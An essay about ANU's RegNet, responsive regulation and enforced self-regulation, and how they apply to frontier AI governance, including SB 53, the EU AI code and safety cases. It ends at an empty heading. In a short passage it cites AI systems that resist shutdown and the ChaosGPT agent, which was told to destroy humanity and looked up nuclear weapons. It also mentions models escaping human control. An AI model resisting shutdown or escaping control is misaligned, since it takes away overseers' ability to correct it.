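# RegNet at the Australian National University and the application of responsive regulation to AI

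## What is RegNet, and what has it studied about technology and AI?

RegNet, the School of Regulation and Global Governance, is a research and teaching school at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. It is the academic home of responsive regulation, the theory that a regulator should try persuasion first and escalate towards penalties when persuasion fails. John Braithwaite, one of the school's two founders, set out the theory with the American lawyer Ian Ayres in 1992, some years before the school existed, and he and his colleagues in Canberra later extended it. Writers on AI policy have since asked whether it fits the companies that build the most capable AI models. RegNet's own work on AI has mostly examined instead how automated decisions about welfare and aid affect the people subject to them.

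The school defines "regulation" unusually broadly, as any deliberate steering of conduct, by the state or by others, with or without legal rules. RegNet (2021) counts private organisations, religious institutions, international networks and customary leaders among the world's regulators. An insurer that refuses to cover a factory without sprinklers is therefore regulating the factory, and an AI company that writes its own policy on which models it will release is regulating itself. The definition is so broad that it is hard to name an organised activity it excludes, but it lets researchers ask who actually controls a firm's behaviour before they ask what the law requires.

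### The school and its people

RegNet began as the Regulatory Institutions Network, which John and Valerie Braithwaite set up at the start of the 2000s with strategic funding from the university. Within a few years it had more than 40 staff across four parts of ANU and about A$32 million in funding. In 2007 John Braithwaite, Cary Coglianese and David Levi-Faur launched *Regulation & Governance*, which became the flagship journal of the field. The network became a School in the mid-2010s and kept its old abbreviation. In 2017 ANU Press published *Regulatory Theory*, a free handbook of the main theories, concepts and methods, written by people who worked at RegNet or were connected with it. The school was then part of ANU's College of Asia and the Pacific and is now part of the College of Law, Governance and Policy. Its director is Kathryn Henne, who came from a research chair at the University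 of Waterloo in Canada.

People outside Australia can easily underrate RegNet's influence on working regulators. ANZSOG, a school that trains public servants in Australia and New Zealand, says that for much of the twentieth century regulators simply came from the trade they oversaw, so builders regulated builders and kindergarten teachers regulated childcare. In its account, scholars such as John Braithwaite and Neil Gunningham developed a theory of regulators' work in the 1990s, and RegNet became the academic home for that theory.

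John Braithwaite is best known for responsive regulation and for restorative justice, which brings offenders and the people they harmed together to repair the damage. Valerie Braithwaite studies what she calls motivational postures, the stances people take towards an authority, from commitment to disengagement. Peter Drahos, who edited the 2017 handbook, traced how rules on intellectual property and business became global. Peter Grabosky worked on cybercrime and on regulation by people outside government. Gunningham developed smart regulation, in which the state, industry and third parties such as insurers apply a mix of instruments. All five held posts at ANU.

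Clifford Shearing, who studies policing by bodies other than the police, worked at RegNet in its early years and then moved to Cape Town. *Criminology and the Anthropocene* (Shearing, 2015) still listed ANU as one of his four affiliations. Christine Parker, who studies meta-regulation (the regulation of how firms regulate themselves), is better described as an associate of RegNet. She contributed to the handbook but made her career mainly in other Australian law schools.

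### Harms as people live them

Henne studies how science and technology shape regulation, and her Justice and Technoscience Lab (JusTech) does most of the school's research on AI. She told Benjamin Hosking in an ANU interview that the lab began in 2019 to support students who worried about the unintended harms of new technologies. Its members also study climate finance, neurotechnology and digital public infrastructure. They look for effects that policymakers did not anticipate, usually by talking to the people affected, and explain their findings in terms that engineers and officials can use.

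Henne brought this approach to AI law in a talk at Macquarie University's *Artificial Intelligence, Law and Society* (2025), a Sydney conference that RegNet co-hosted. In the title, she called the talk a "reflection on harmscapes", a term from criminologists including Shearing. The review article *Conceptualizing Policing and Security* uses the term for harms from cyberspace and from human changes to the earth, which challenge older ideas of what policing is. According to RegNet's (2025) summary, Henne argued that risk-based rules can miss harms as people experience them, and she outlined a way to record those harms across places and scales.

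*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), a paper that Henne supervised, makes a longer written case against risk-based rules. It criticizes the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into tiers. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in areas like hiring, education and policing. A third tier carries only transparency duties, and the Act leaves the rest unregulated.

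Fry starts from the conventional formula for risk, the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its impact. The formula works when someone can list the possible outcomes and measure how often each occurs, as an engineer can for the parts of a machine. Fry doubts that anyone can do this for new AI systems in everyday use. Fry also cites two difficulties raised by the British legal scholar Julia Black. Calling an outcome undesirable is a value judgement, and some harms, such as poverty and the loss of a species, have no common scale. Even in an old field like food inspection, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom scored the risk of food businesses differently under the same European rules and reached different results.

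Fry then asks whose harms are on the list, drawing on a 2023 catalogue of harms from algorithms that Henne wrote with Renee Shelby and others. It includes familiar harms, such as the unfair distribution of jobs or money, and some that are easier to overlook. For example, a speech recognition system that fails on certain accents forces people to change how they talk to use it. An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women. Fry regards this result as a serious harm, and argues that regulators overlook such cases because the people who draw up the tiers seldom experience them.

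The two complaints are in tension. If nobody can calculate the probabilities, a legislature must use judgement to decide which uses to restrict, and the Act's list of uses is such a judgement. The lack of a calculation is therefore a weak objection to the Act. The better objection concerns who took part in the judgement and how easily others can reopen it. Fry's analysis also focuses on the four tiers, but the duties that matter most to developers of the largest models are in a separate part of the Act, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

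Fry looks for remedies in theories with RegNet roots, including smart regulation and nodal governance. In nodal governance, Drahos, Shearing and Scott Burris describe power as a web of "nodes", such as legislatures, firms, charities and gangs, each of which can govern others with whatever resources it has. A regulator who thinks this way would look for allies outside government. Fry offers the idea as a direction for research and does not design a scheme.

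Jenna Harb, a research fellow at the school, has done the most detailed fieldwork. Her article *Repair work, resistance and the invisible data labour* (2025) is about digital cash aid for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. The programmes she studied used biometrics to identify people and automated targeting to decide who was poor enough to qualify. Both broke down because the data had gaps, the technology failed, and the rules were inflexible. Aid staff, refugees and their neighbours then did what Harb calls repair work, the small daily tasks that keep a faulty system going. Much of it was unpaid, and hardly anyone counted it as work. It also gave people room to resist rules they thought unjust.

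Harb's doctoral research used observation and interviews in the Middle East, Europe and North America. According to RegNet, she also studied the response to the Beirut port explosion. Ethnography of this kind can reveal labour that a technical audit would miss. An auditor who tested only the software in Lebanon might conclude that the programme worked without noticing that it did so because refugees and junior staff kept patching it. Ethnography cannot, however, measure how often a system wrongly refuses aid.

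The school's technology research extends beyond welfare. Roderic Broadhurst, a criminologist whose death the school marked in 2025, joined ANU in 2009 and studied malware detection, organised crime and offending in China and Cambodia. He trained doctoral students and interns through the ANU Cybercrime Observatory. Two RegNet professors, Anthea Roberts and Miranda Forsyth, co-founded Dragonfly Thinking, which uses AI tools to help governments analyse complicated problems.

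The school also offers a Master of Technology Governance and a shorter graduate certificate. In January 2026 it cut the master's from 72 units to 48 to suit people with jobs. Henne's courses include one on regulating disruptive technologies, according to ANU. RegNet says enrolments across all its programmes rose by 500% in three years, but it doesn't give the starting number.

### Robodebt

The Australian background to this work is Robodebt, the popular name for an automated scheme that the federal government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. The scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If that figure exceeded what the person had reported, the system produced a debt.

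A simplified example shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, earns nothing, and correctly receives A$500 each time. She then finds a job, leaves the benefit, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$50. The system therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, and it claims A$5,850 that she does not owe.

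People could escape such a debt by producing payslips, sometimes from years earlier, so the burden of proof had shifted from the government to the citizen. In late 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Refunds and a class action settlement followed, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

Robodebt used simple calculations rather than machine learning, but it became the standard Australian warning about AI in government. *Robo-debt offers lessons for closing AI gaps in public administration* (2019) reports the view of the welfare lawyer Terry Carney, who is not a RegNet scholar, that rushed design and a poor understanding of clients had held back AI in public administration. That diagnosis is right but incomplete. The central fault was legal, and a better model with the same legal premise would still have issued unlawful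 debts, and done so more efficiently.

Valerie Braithwaite focused on how the scheme affected the relationship between citizens and the state. In *Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt* (2020), she argued that governments that lose their integrity threaten democracy. The argument follows from her work on motivational postures. People cooperate with a tax or welfare office partly because they believe it deals honestly with them. An office that accuses them on bad evidence, and persists after critics point out the mistake, gives them a reason to stop cooperating. On this view, refunds could not repair all the harm Robodebt did, because much of it was not financial.

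Henne worked with researchers at the University of New South Wales on a 2025 report about generative AI in policy work. In an accompanying article, Henne (2025) and her co-authors asked whether the government should go slowly while it rebuilt trust after Robodebt. They wrote that senior public servants expected productivity gains but feared the risks.

### AI policy and catastrophic risk

The Australian government has consulted the public on AI regulation several times since 2023, but no submission from RegNet has been found. The school does take part in public inquiries on other subjects. In September 2025, for example, RegNet professor Christian Downie gave evidence to a Senate committee on climate misinformation. The closest thing to a response on AI is Fry's critique of the government's interim report, which favoured a risk-based approach. In that report, the government noted that this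 approach might fail to predict some risks, including those from frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.

Little of the school's work concerns catastrophic AI risk, meaning AI that could help to kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Fry discusses it briefly, mentioning systems that resist being shut down and ChaosGPT, an agent that a developer built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and told to destroy humanity. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but achieved nothing. Fry agrees that governments should try to make catastrophes less likely, but uses them mainly to show that the probability of some harms can't be calculated. John Braithwaite writes about catastrophe in his 2024 book *Simple Solutions to Complex Catastrophes*, but its subtitle lists peace, climate, finance and health, not AI.

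Some of this focus is deliberate. Henne told Hosking that people who work on AI are good at identifying certain acute risks, but worse at seeing minor faults that cascade once a system operates at scale. Researchers who study loss of control would dispute the first claim. Her remarks on the industry are closer to their concerns. She said that AI could learn from aviation about when to pause, and that self-regulation works only where an industry has settled norms and agrees that it must prevent harm. Even then, she added, a government or other third party often has to impose sanctions to maintain the norms, and AI has no such arrangement yet. She also warned of ritualism, RegNet's term for following the procedures of regulation without commitment to its goals.

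## How does responsive regulation work, and what happened when it was tested?

Henne's view that an industry's norms often need outside sanctions is an old one at RegNet. When Ayres and Braithwaite set out the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), regulators and scholars had long been arguing about why companies obey the law. Most scholars thought companies had to fear punishment, while most regulators thought persuasion worked. Ayres and Braithwaite thought each side was right about some firms some of the time, and asked when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade.

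Their case for trying persuasion first is mostly practical. Prosecution is slow and expensive, and it takes inspectors away from inspecting mines. It also offends managers who meant to comply and drives industries to teach their members how to fight back. Braithwaite added in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that detailed rules cannot keep up where technology changes quickly, so regulators there have to rely heavily on persuasion. But firms that care only about money will take advantage of a regulator that uses only persuasion.

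### The enforcement pyramid

Suppose an inspector finds that a nursing home ties confused residents to their chairs to save on staff. She first talks to the director of nursing about the residents' welfare, and they agree on a plan. If nothing has changed by the next visit, she sends a warning letter. The next steps are a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, suspension of the home's licence and finally its permanent loss. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because they expect most cases to end at the bottom. They offer the steps only as an example and say that a different set would suit banks.

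The conversation at the bottom of the pyramid depends on the penalties at the top, because the director knows that ignoring the inspector can lead to them. A severe penalty does not have this effect on its own. A broadcasting regulator that can only take a television station off the air cannot do so over a minor breach, because the public would not accept it, and the station knows that. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott calls a set of powers without intermediate steps a "broken pyramid". He gives Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007 as an example of a well-built pyramid. Between a warning and a prosecution, the Irish regulator can issue a compliance notice, seek a written undertaking, obtain a prohibition order or demand a fixed payment.

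The middle rungs also discourage stalling. A factory that negotiates for two years before fitting a filter saves two years of the filter's cost, even if it eventually gives in. Stalling is no longer worthwhile if each refusal brings a larger penalty and more frequent inspections.

When a firm reforms, the regulator returns to milder measures. Otherwise the firm would gain nothing by reforming, and managers who had argued for obeying the law could not point to any benefit. Some owners would rather lose the business than take orders, and fines do not change their behavior. The most severe sanction must therefore be able to stop the harm without the owner's cooperation, usually by closing the business.

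Ayres and Braithwaite add a second pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the bottom. The next level is enforced self-regulation, in which firms write rules that the state approves and enforces. At the top, the state issues direct commands and punishes violations automatically. The threat of tighter law gives a trade association a reason to discipline its members.

The book's boldest claim is that a taller pyramid produces gentler regulation. The claim came from Grabosky and Braithwaite's study of 96 Australian agencies, which found a cluster of "benign big guns". These agencies, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not measure how well any agency achieved its goals. A regulator may never use its powers because everybody obeys it or because it is afraid to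 use them, and the enforcement record looks the same in both cases. In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) later accepted that evidence on nonviolence refutes the benign big gun as a general theory.

John Braithwaite and his colleagues also came to think that the pyramid focused too much on failure. His website describes a matching pyramid of supports, in which regulators look for strengths and expand them, with praise at the base and prizes or grants further up. They hope the best firms will raise the standard of self-regulation and then bring slower firms towards it. Another addition, networked escalation, lets a weak regulator recruit allies when it lacks penalties of its own.

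### The repeated game

The game theory behind the pyramid came from the American political scientist John Scholz. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz 1984) starts with two pollution cases in California. In one district, the agency let a firm alter its production process instead of installing the scrubber the law required. Emissions fell more than they would have with the scrubber, at a cost Scholz put at perhaps $2 million a year. In the other, a firm fought the agency over a similar rule. It probably spent more than $3 million a year, installed the smallest scrubber it legally could, and ran it badly.

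Cooperation was better for both sides, but each had a reason to betray the other. The firm could exaggerate how much pollution its new process prevented. The agency could accept the improvement and then demand the scrubber as well. If they meet only once, each is safer assuming the worst, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated encounters can change this if the regulator plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the firm's last move.

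Some illustrative payoffs to the firm show how:

| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm cheats | 5 | 1 |

Let *w* be the weight that the firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. A firm that always complies earns 3 each round, for a total value of 3/(1 − *w*). A firm that alternates between cheating and complying, starting with a cheat, earns 5, then 0, then 5 again, because the regulator punishes each cheat in the following round. Its total value is 5/(1 − *w*²). Constant compliance does at least as well when 3(1 + *w*) is at least 5, which means *w* must be at least 2/3.

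| Firm's policy | Total if *w* = 0.8 | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 15 | 6 |
| Alternate | 13.9 | 6.67 |
| Always cheat | 9 | 6 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs, and Scholz's own dollar figures put it at one half. The weight is the firm's patience multiplied by the chance of another round. A firm that values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's and sees a 70% chance of meeting the regulator again has a weight of 0.63, so with the payoffs above it would do better to alternate. A company that expects to be bankrupt or sold by next year has little reason to comply.

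The calculations also make the demanding assumption that the regulator notices every cheat. If it keeps cooperating after cheats it misses, constant compliance stops being the best policy once the regulator misses more than one cheat in six, even at a weight of 0.8. Inspection therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty, and a pyramid that shows only penalties can hide this.

### Tripartism and capture

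Repeated contact between regulators and firms makes cooperation worthwhile, but it also encourages capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies prosecuted less when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors repeatedly visited the same firms, and when many inspectors had once worked in the industry. These conditions foster both trust and corruption. The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors, but this destroys the relationships that cooperation needs.

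Ayres and Braithwaite propose to keep the relationships between regulators and firms but let an outsider watch them. Under tripartism, a public interest group gets access to all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In workplace safety, for example, an elected union representative walks round the factory with the inspector, attends the meeting afterwards and receives the report. If the inspector lets a dangerous machine keep running, the representative can take the matter to court.

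Firms can capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, to compete for the seat. They think some influence by firms is beneficial. For example, an agency that has learned to care about a firm's costs may stop demanding a scrubber from a firm that has already cut its emissions some other way, which benefits everyone. Influence is harmful when it stops the agency from punishing cheats. They concede that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no money or expertise, and they struggle to name a natural third party for corporate tax.

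### Evidence from mines, nursing homes and tax offices

The theory grew out of Braithwaite's fieldwork for his 1984 book on the pharmaceutical industry and for *To Punish or Persuade* (1985), on coal mine safety. He interviewed executives, watched companies and inspectors at work, and found that the same people could be greedy at some times and conscientious at others. One drug company kept fairly high standards in a poor country with effectively no regulation of medicines. Mine safety directors would take an inspector aside, point out a hazard that head office would not pay to fix, and ask him to insist that the company fix it. A friendly inspector could learn things this way that a hostile one would not, and then use them to punish. Executives have every reason to flatter themselves, and Braithwaite says he disbelieved some of them. These are still good observations of motive, but they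 do not establish that firms under a pyramid behave better than firms without one.

The work on Australian nursing homes came closer to a test. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite compared homes' compliance with care standards at two inspections, about two years apart. Compliance improved where inspectors expressed clear disapproval of failures while treating staff with respect. It fell where inspectors stigmatised staff or were merely tolerant. The decline under tolerant inspectors matters most for the theory, because it separates persuasion from leniency. However, the study tested the manner of inspectors at the bottom of the pyramid and provides little evidence about escalation.

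The theory's largest trial in government was in taxation. The Australian Taxation Office began a campaign against undeclared cash income in July 1997. Shover, Job and Carroll, in *Organisational capacity for responsive regulation*, describe how it adopted a responsive model some months later and tried it on small building firms. The model drew on Valerie Braithwaite's five motivational postures. Commitment means believing in the system, and capitulation means going along with it. Resistance means seeing the authority as unfair and wanting to fight it, and disengagement means no longer caring what it thinks. Game-playing means treating the law as something to bend to one's own purposes. Her surveys of taxpayers found that one person can hold several postures at once, so a tax office that sorts people into good and bad is likely to misjudge most of them.

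### Surveys and reviews

The most informative survey concerns the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), whose chairman until 2003, Allan Fels, was famous for denouncing companies in the press. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, wrote to the 2,321 largest Australian businesses they could readily contact and got 999 usable replies, a response rate of 43%. The firms fell into three groups. The largest group (46%) saw the ACCC as a serious threat but not very fair. Another 35% saw it as fairer and less threatening. A responsive regulator ought to look both strong and fair, but only 19% saw the ACCC that way.

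Firms that did not feel threatened did less to manage their compliance than firms that did. The difference shrank but remained when Parker and Nielsen allowed for size, resources, management and past dealings with the ACCC. Firms in the strong-and-fair group did about as much as the threatened ones, but they also felt a greater duty to obey the law and were less inclined to resist or play games. Fairness therefore seems to be associated more with firms' attitudes than with what they do to comply. Firms that found the ACCC more accommodating were also somewhat more resistant, which fits poorly with the theory.

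Firms reported all of this themselves, at a single point in time. A firm may find the regulator fair because it already obeys the law. The regulator's image also had little influence on attitudes. Which of the three groups a firm belonged to, together with its size, resources and the other factors, explained between 2% and 6% of the variation in attitudes, compared with 36% for compliance management.

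In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), Nielsen and Parker looked for the escalation itself by measuring how firms perceived the agency's reactions at each stage of an investigation. They found little evidence of tit-for-tat in practice. Where it did occur, they found a little evidence that it affected behaviour and none that it affected attitudes. They also tested a gentler version of the theory based on restorative justice, which Braithwaite had joined to the pyramid in *Restorative Justice and Responsive Regulation* (2002). That version affected attitudes but not behaviour. These results agree with the three groups, which is reassuring, but both come from the same survey.

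A wider review gives the theory some support, with large reservations. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. Laws alone and punishment alone had no significant deterrent effect. Regulatory policy, such as regular inspection, deterred companies, but the effect varied with the type of study. Only combinations of treatments consistently deterred both individuals and companies, a result the reviewers linked to responsive regulation.

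However, an agency can combine treatments without following a pyramid, for example by fining some firms and training others at random. The review by Schell-Busey and colleagues is therefore better evidence against relying on punishment alone than for any particular order of steps. The evaluation body 3ie, which grades such reviews, gives it a confidence rating of "low". *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite 2016) praises the reviewers' diligence but notes that the underlying studies had limits for most of the tests. Braithwaite's website nonetheless lists the review among publications that "provide evidence that responsive regulation is effective".

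### Neighbours, customers and a "social licence"

Firms also face pressure from people other than regulators. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Tighter law had cut pollution everywhere, but some mills went well beyond what the law required. The country's style of regulation explained little of the difference between mills. Managers' attitudes explained more, as did what the researchers called a social licence, meaning the demands of neighbours, environmental groups and others whose anger could cost a mill money or bring stricter rules. Pulp mills are particularly exposed to this kind of pressure because they cannot move and people nearby can smell them.

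Big companies in general may be harder to embarrass. Nielsen and Parker's *To What Extent Do Third Parties Influence Business Compliance?* (2008) found that firms worry about third parties but change little of what they do as a result. This is a problem for tripartism if the third party can only complain. Ayres and Braithwaite insisted that it have the power to prosecute, and the finding suggests that they were right.

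A recent RegNet study, *Growing Restorative Regulation* (Forsyth 2026), draws on several years of ethnography at the Environment Protection Authority in the state of Victoria, which it treats as the beginnings of a restorative regulator. The book examines this approach in approvals, inspections and the repair of damage, with local and Indigenous communities taking part. Such research can show whether inspectors manage to work in the new way, but finding out whether rivers get cleaner as a result would require comparing the agency with others.

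### Is persuasion the right place to start?

Regulators do not always begin at the bottom of the pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who turned it upside down when enforcing new energy efficiency rules. They were strict while they knew little about the firms, and became flexible once they had seen who was willing to comply. This departs from the theory less than it seems to, because in the arithmetic above the regulator's opening move matters less than its readiness to change it. Still, starting strict can give regulators information that Ayres and Braithwaite expected them to get by being friendly.

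Lawyers worry that two firms can commit the same breach and receive different treatment. Scott argues that regulators should therefore publish their enforcement policies, which Britain partly did through its Enforcement Concordat of 1998 and a statute of 2008. Publication addresses secrecy more than unequal treatment. The better defence is that a firm that has refused three requests to fix a machine is no longer in the same position as one that fixed it when first asked.

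Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, accept the pyramid but want regulators to respond to much more than a firm's latest behaviour. A regulator should also consider how the firm thinks, what other institutions surround it, how different regulatory tools interfere with each other, and whether the regulator's own programme is working. For example, a small builder who breaks a safety rule because he cannot understand it needs training rather than a larger fine. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesises that escalation works only where the regulator can bring the law into line with the morals of the people it governs. Ayres and Braithwaite can fairly reply that they called responsiveness an attitude and denied that any single programme was best, but this flexibility makes their theory hard to prove wrong.

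In 2013, after the global financial crisis, the Canadian legal scholar Cristie Ford asked whether responsive regulation could scale up to global finance, where relationships are weaker and the risks far more uncertain. The theory took shape in mines and nursing homes, where an inspector can get to know the manager and both can recognise a danger when they see it. In finance, a regulator cannot copy a bank's last move if neither can tell whether that move was cooperative, and tripartism helps only if the third party understands the product better than the regulator and the bank do.

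The most damaging case for responsive regulation came from Australia. A royal commission under Kenneth Hayne, a former High Court judge, reported in 2019 on misconduct in banking and finance. Among other things, firms had charged customers for advice they never gave, in some cases after the customer had died. Hayne found that the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), had seldom taken large firms to court. ASIC habitually asked how it could settle a matter by agreement, and Hayne told it to ask first whether a court should decide the consequences.

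On its face this does not refute the theory, because Ayres and Braithwaite predicted that profit-seeking firms would exploit a regulator that only persuades, and the banks did. ASIC hardly used the sanctions at the top of its pyramid against the firms that mattered most. Some of those sanctions were also weak. For many breaches of the corporations law, the largest civil penalty for a company was A$1 million until Parliament raised it in 2019.

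But if this defence counts every success for the theory and blames every failure on bad practice, no evidence can count against the theory. The failure was also not isolated, since Nielsen and Parker had already found little tit-for-tat in practice at another Australian regulator. Escalation is expensive and risks a public defeat, whereas a settlement ends the dispute, so an agency that starts with persuasion has many reasons not to escalate. Hayne's evidence therefore weakens the theory's practical advice but not its game theory. A regulator that favours persuasion needs something to make it escalate when persuasion fails, such as a published deadline or an outsider with the right to sue.

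## Can AI developers be made to write and keep their own safety rules?

A regulator is more likely to escalate if someone inside the firm has to tell it when persuasion has failed. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, published ten years before *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) proposed a way to arrange this. Each firm would write its own rules, the state would approve them, and breaking them would be an offence. Frontier AI developers already write their own safety rules, so this proposal is closer to current AI practice than the enforcement pyramid is.

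### How enforced self-regulation works

For example, a government might order a coal company to write safety rules for its own mines. Miners and other citizens can comment on the draft. An agency then approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, using minimum standards set by the legislature. The company pays for its own inspectors, who work separately from the managers responsible for production. If they find that a tunnel roof lacks the supports the rules require, they tell management to fix it. If management refuses, the head inspector must report the refusal to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Government inspectors still make some surprise visits, but they mostly check that the company's inspectors are independent and tough. The state can prosecute the company for breaking its own approved rules.

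Braithwaite's main reason was that governments cannot afford enough inspectors. He had interviewed more than 200 senior executives at 50 multinational companies and found that some drug companies inspected themselves far more thoroughly than the state did. At one Australian factory, three inspectors from the American head office arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one person for one day a year and gave notice. Company inspectors could also set traps that officials legally could not. One quality manager slipped weak samples into his own laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them.

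He also thought that firms would write better rules. A rule for one company can be short and precise, whereas a rule for a whole economy tends to become enormous or vague, like the duty to keep "true and fair" accounts. A company's own rules can also change quickly. If researchers discover a new cause of cancer in factories, willing firms can tighten their rules at once, without waiting for a rule that suits every industry. This argument is stronger for AI, where a test can become useless within months and many of the people who understand the newest models work for the developers.

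The company's inspectors need to write frankly, which they may not do if officials read everything. The US Food and Drug Administration had faced this problem when it made drug laboratories set up quality assurance units, and it agreed not to ask routinely for the units' findings. Braithwaite proposed keeping the inspectors' reports private as long as management acted on them. A company that overruled its inspectors would lose that privacy.

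Parts of the scheme already existed. American coal companies wrote plans for supporting mine roofs, and a federal agency approved them, usually after a couple of days' work. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for departing from the approved plan. But no industry had the whole scheme, so Braithwaite had no evidence of how the parts would work together.

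He discussed nine objections and thought he could answer most of them. One was that companies would write rules that let them evade the law's purpose. He admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to this, except that companies also evade rules written by others. He also accepted that no one could fully guarantee the inspectors' independence, because managers who couldn't fire them could still cut their travel and give them bad offices. And he agreed that some limits, such as the amount of dust in a coal mine, should be national and not open to negotiation.

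Braithwaite's reassurance that company presidents would seldom overrule quality control works badly for AI. In some drug companies, only the president could do so, and had to do it in writing. Braithwaite thought that risk was usually too great to take for one batch of pills. But releasing a flagship AI model may be its developer's most important commercial decision of the year, so the chief executive has a much stronger reason to overrule a warning.

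### What the current rules leave out

Developers began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. These set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which evaluates AI models, sixteen companies promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four joined later. Only twelve had published one when METR counted them in 2025.

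California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned developers' promise to write and follow their own safety rules into a legal duty when it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

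The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office, and report on each model before putting it on the market. The Commission has been able to fine developers under the Act since August 2026.

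| Step in Braithwaite's scheme | Voluntary frameworks | SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm writes its own rules | By choice | Required of large developers | Required of signatories |
| State approves the rules | No | No | No advance approval, but the AI Office sees them and can object |
| Independent internal inspectors | Varies by company | Firm must describe its governance, but can choose its form | Firm must assign oversight and internal assurance |
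| Overruled warnings go to the state | No | No duty, but the law protects certain staff who report dangers | No duty, but signatories promise not to retaliate |
| State audits the internal inspectors | No | No | Not routinely, but the Commission can demand information |
| State can punish breaches | Not as such | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

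The most important gap is the lack of state approval. Under SB 53, a company breaks the law if it promises outside testing of every model and skips it once, but not if it promises only to consider outside testing and never does any. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. The $1 million penalty does little to counter this, since it is 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that the main duties cover. European law is stronger here, because the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can object that a company's framework fails to do so, but the company doesn't need the Commission's agreement before it starts.

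In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that go beyond the law. Having two documents lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the one the state is most likely to enforce, though this may be only a convenient way to organise the paperwork. An agency with the power to approve frameworks could prevent companies from leaving those promises out.

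### Safety cases

An agency that had to approve a framework would need a way to judge it. American mine officials had standards for seven kinds of roof support, but no comparable standards exist for preventing a model from escaping human control. Regulators in some hazardous industries deal with this problem by making the company prove that its operations are safe. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required each offshore operator to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its installation was safe enough. The operator could not run the installation until the regulator accepted the safety case.

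*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases when deciding whether to develop or deploy a system. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was using safety cases and requiring one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

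Unlike offshore safety cases, which had force because a regulator had to accept the argument, these reviews do not need a regulator's approval. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. These organisations are better placed than a distant official to notice a bad argument, but they are there by agreement with OpenAI and cannot stop a release.

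Even a safety case that someone else must accept can become routine paperwork. A British Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found a similar problem in Australian mining companies. Head offices had designed elaborate safety systems, which some mines used in earnest and others treated largely as form-filling. How a mine used them depended a lot on whether people there trusted management. A regulator that reads only the documents would struggle to tell the two kinds of mine apart.

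### What OpenAI's framework commits it to

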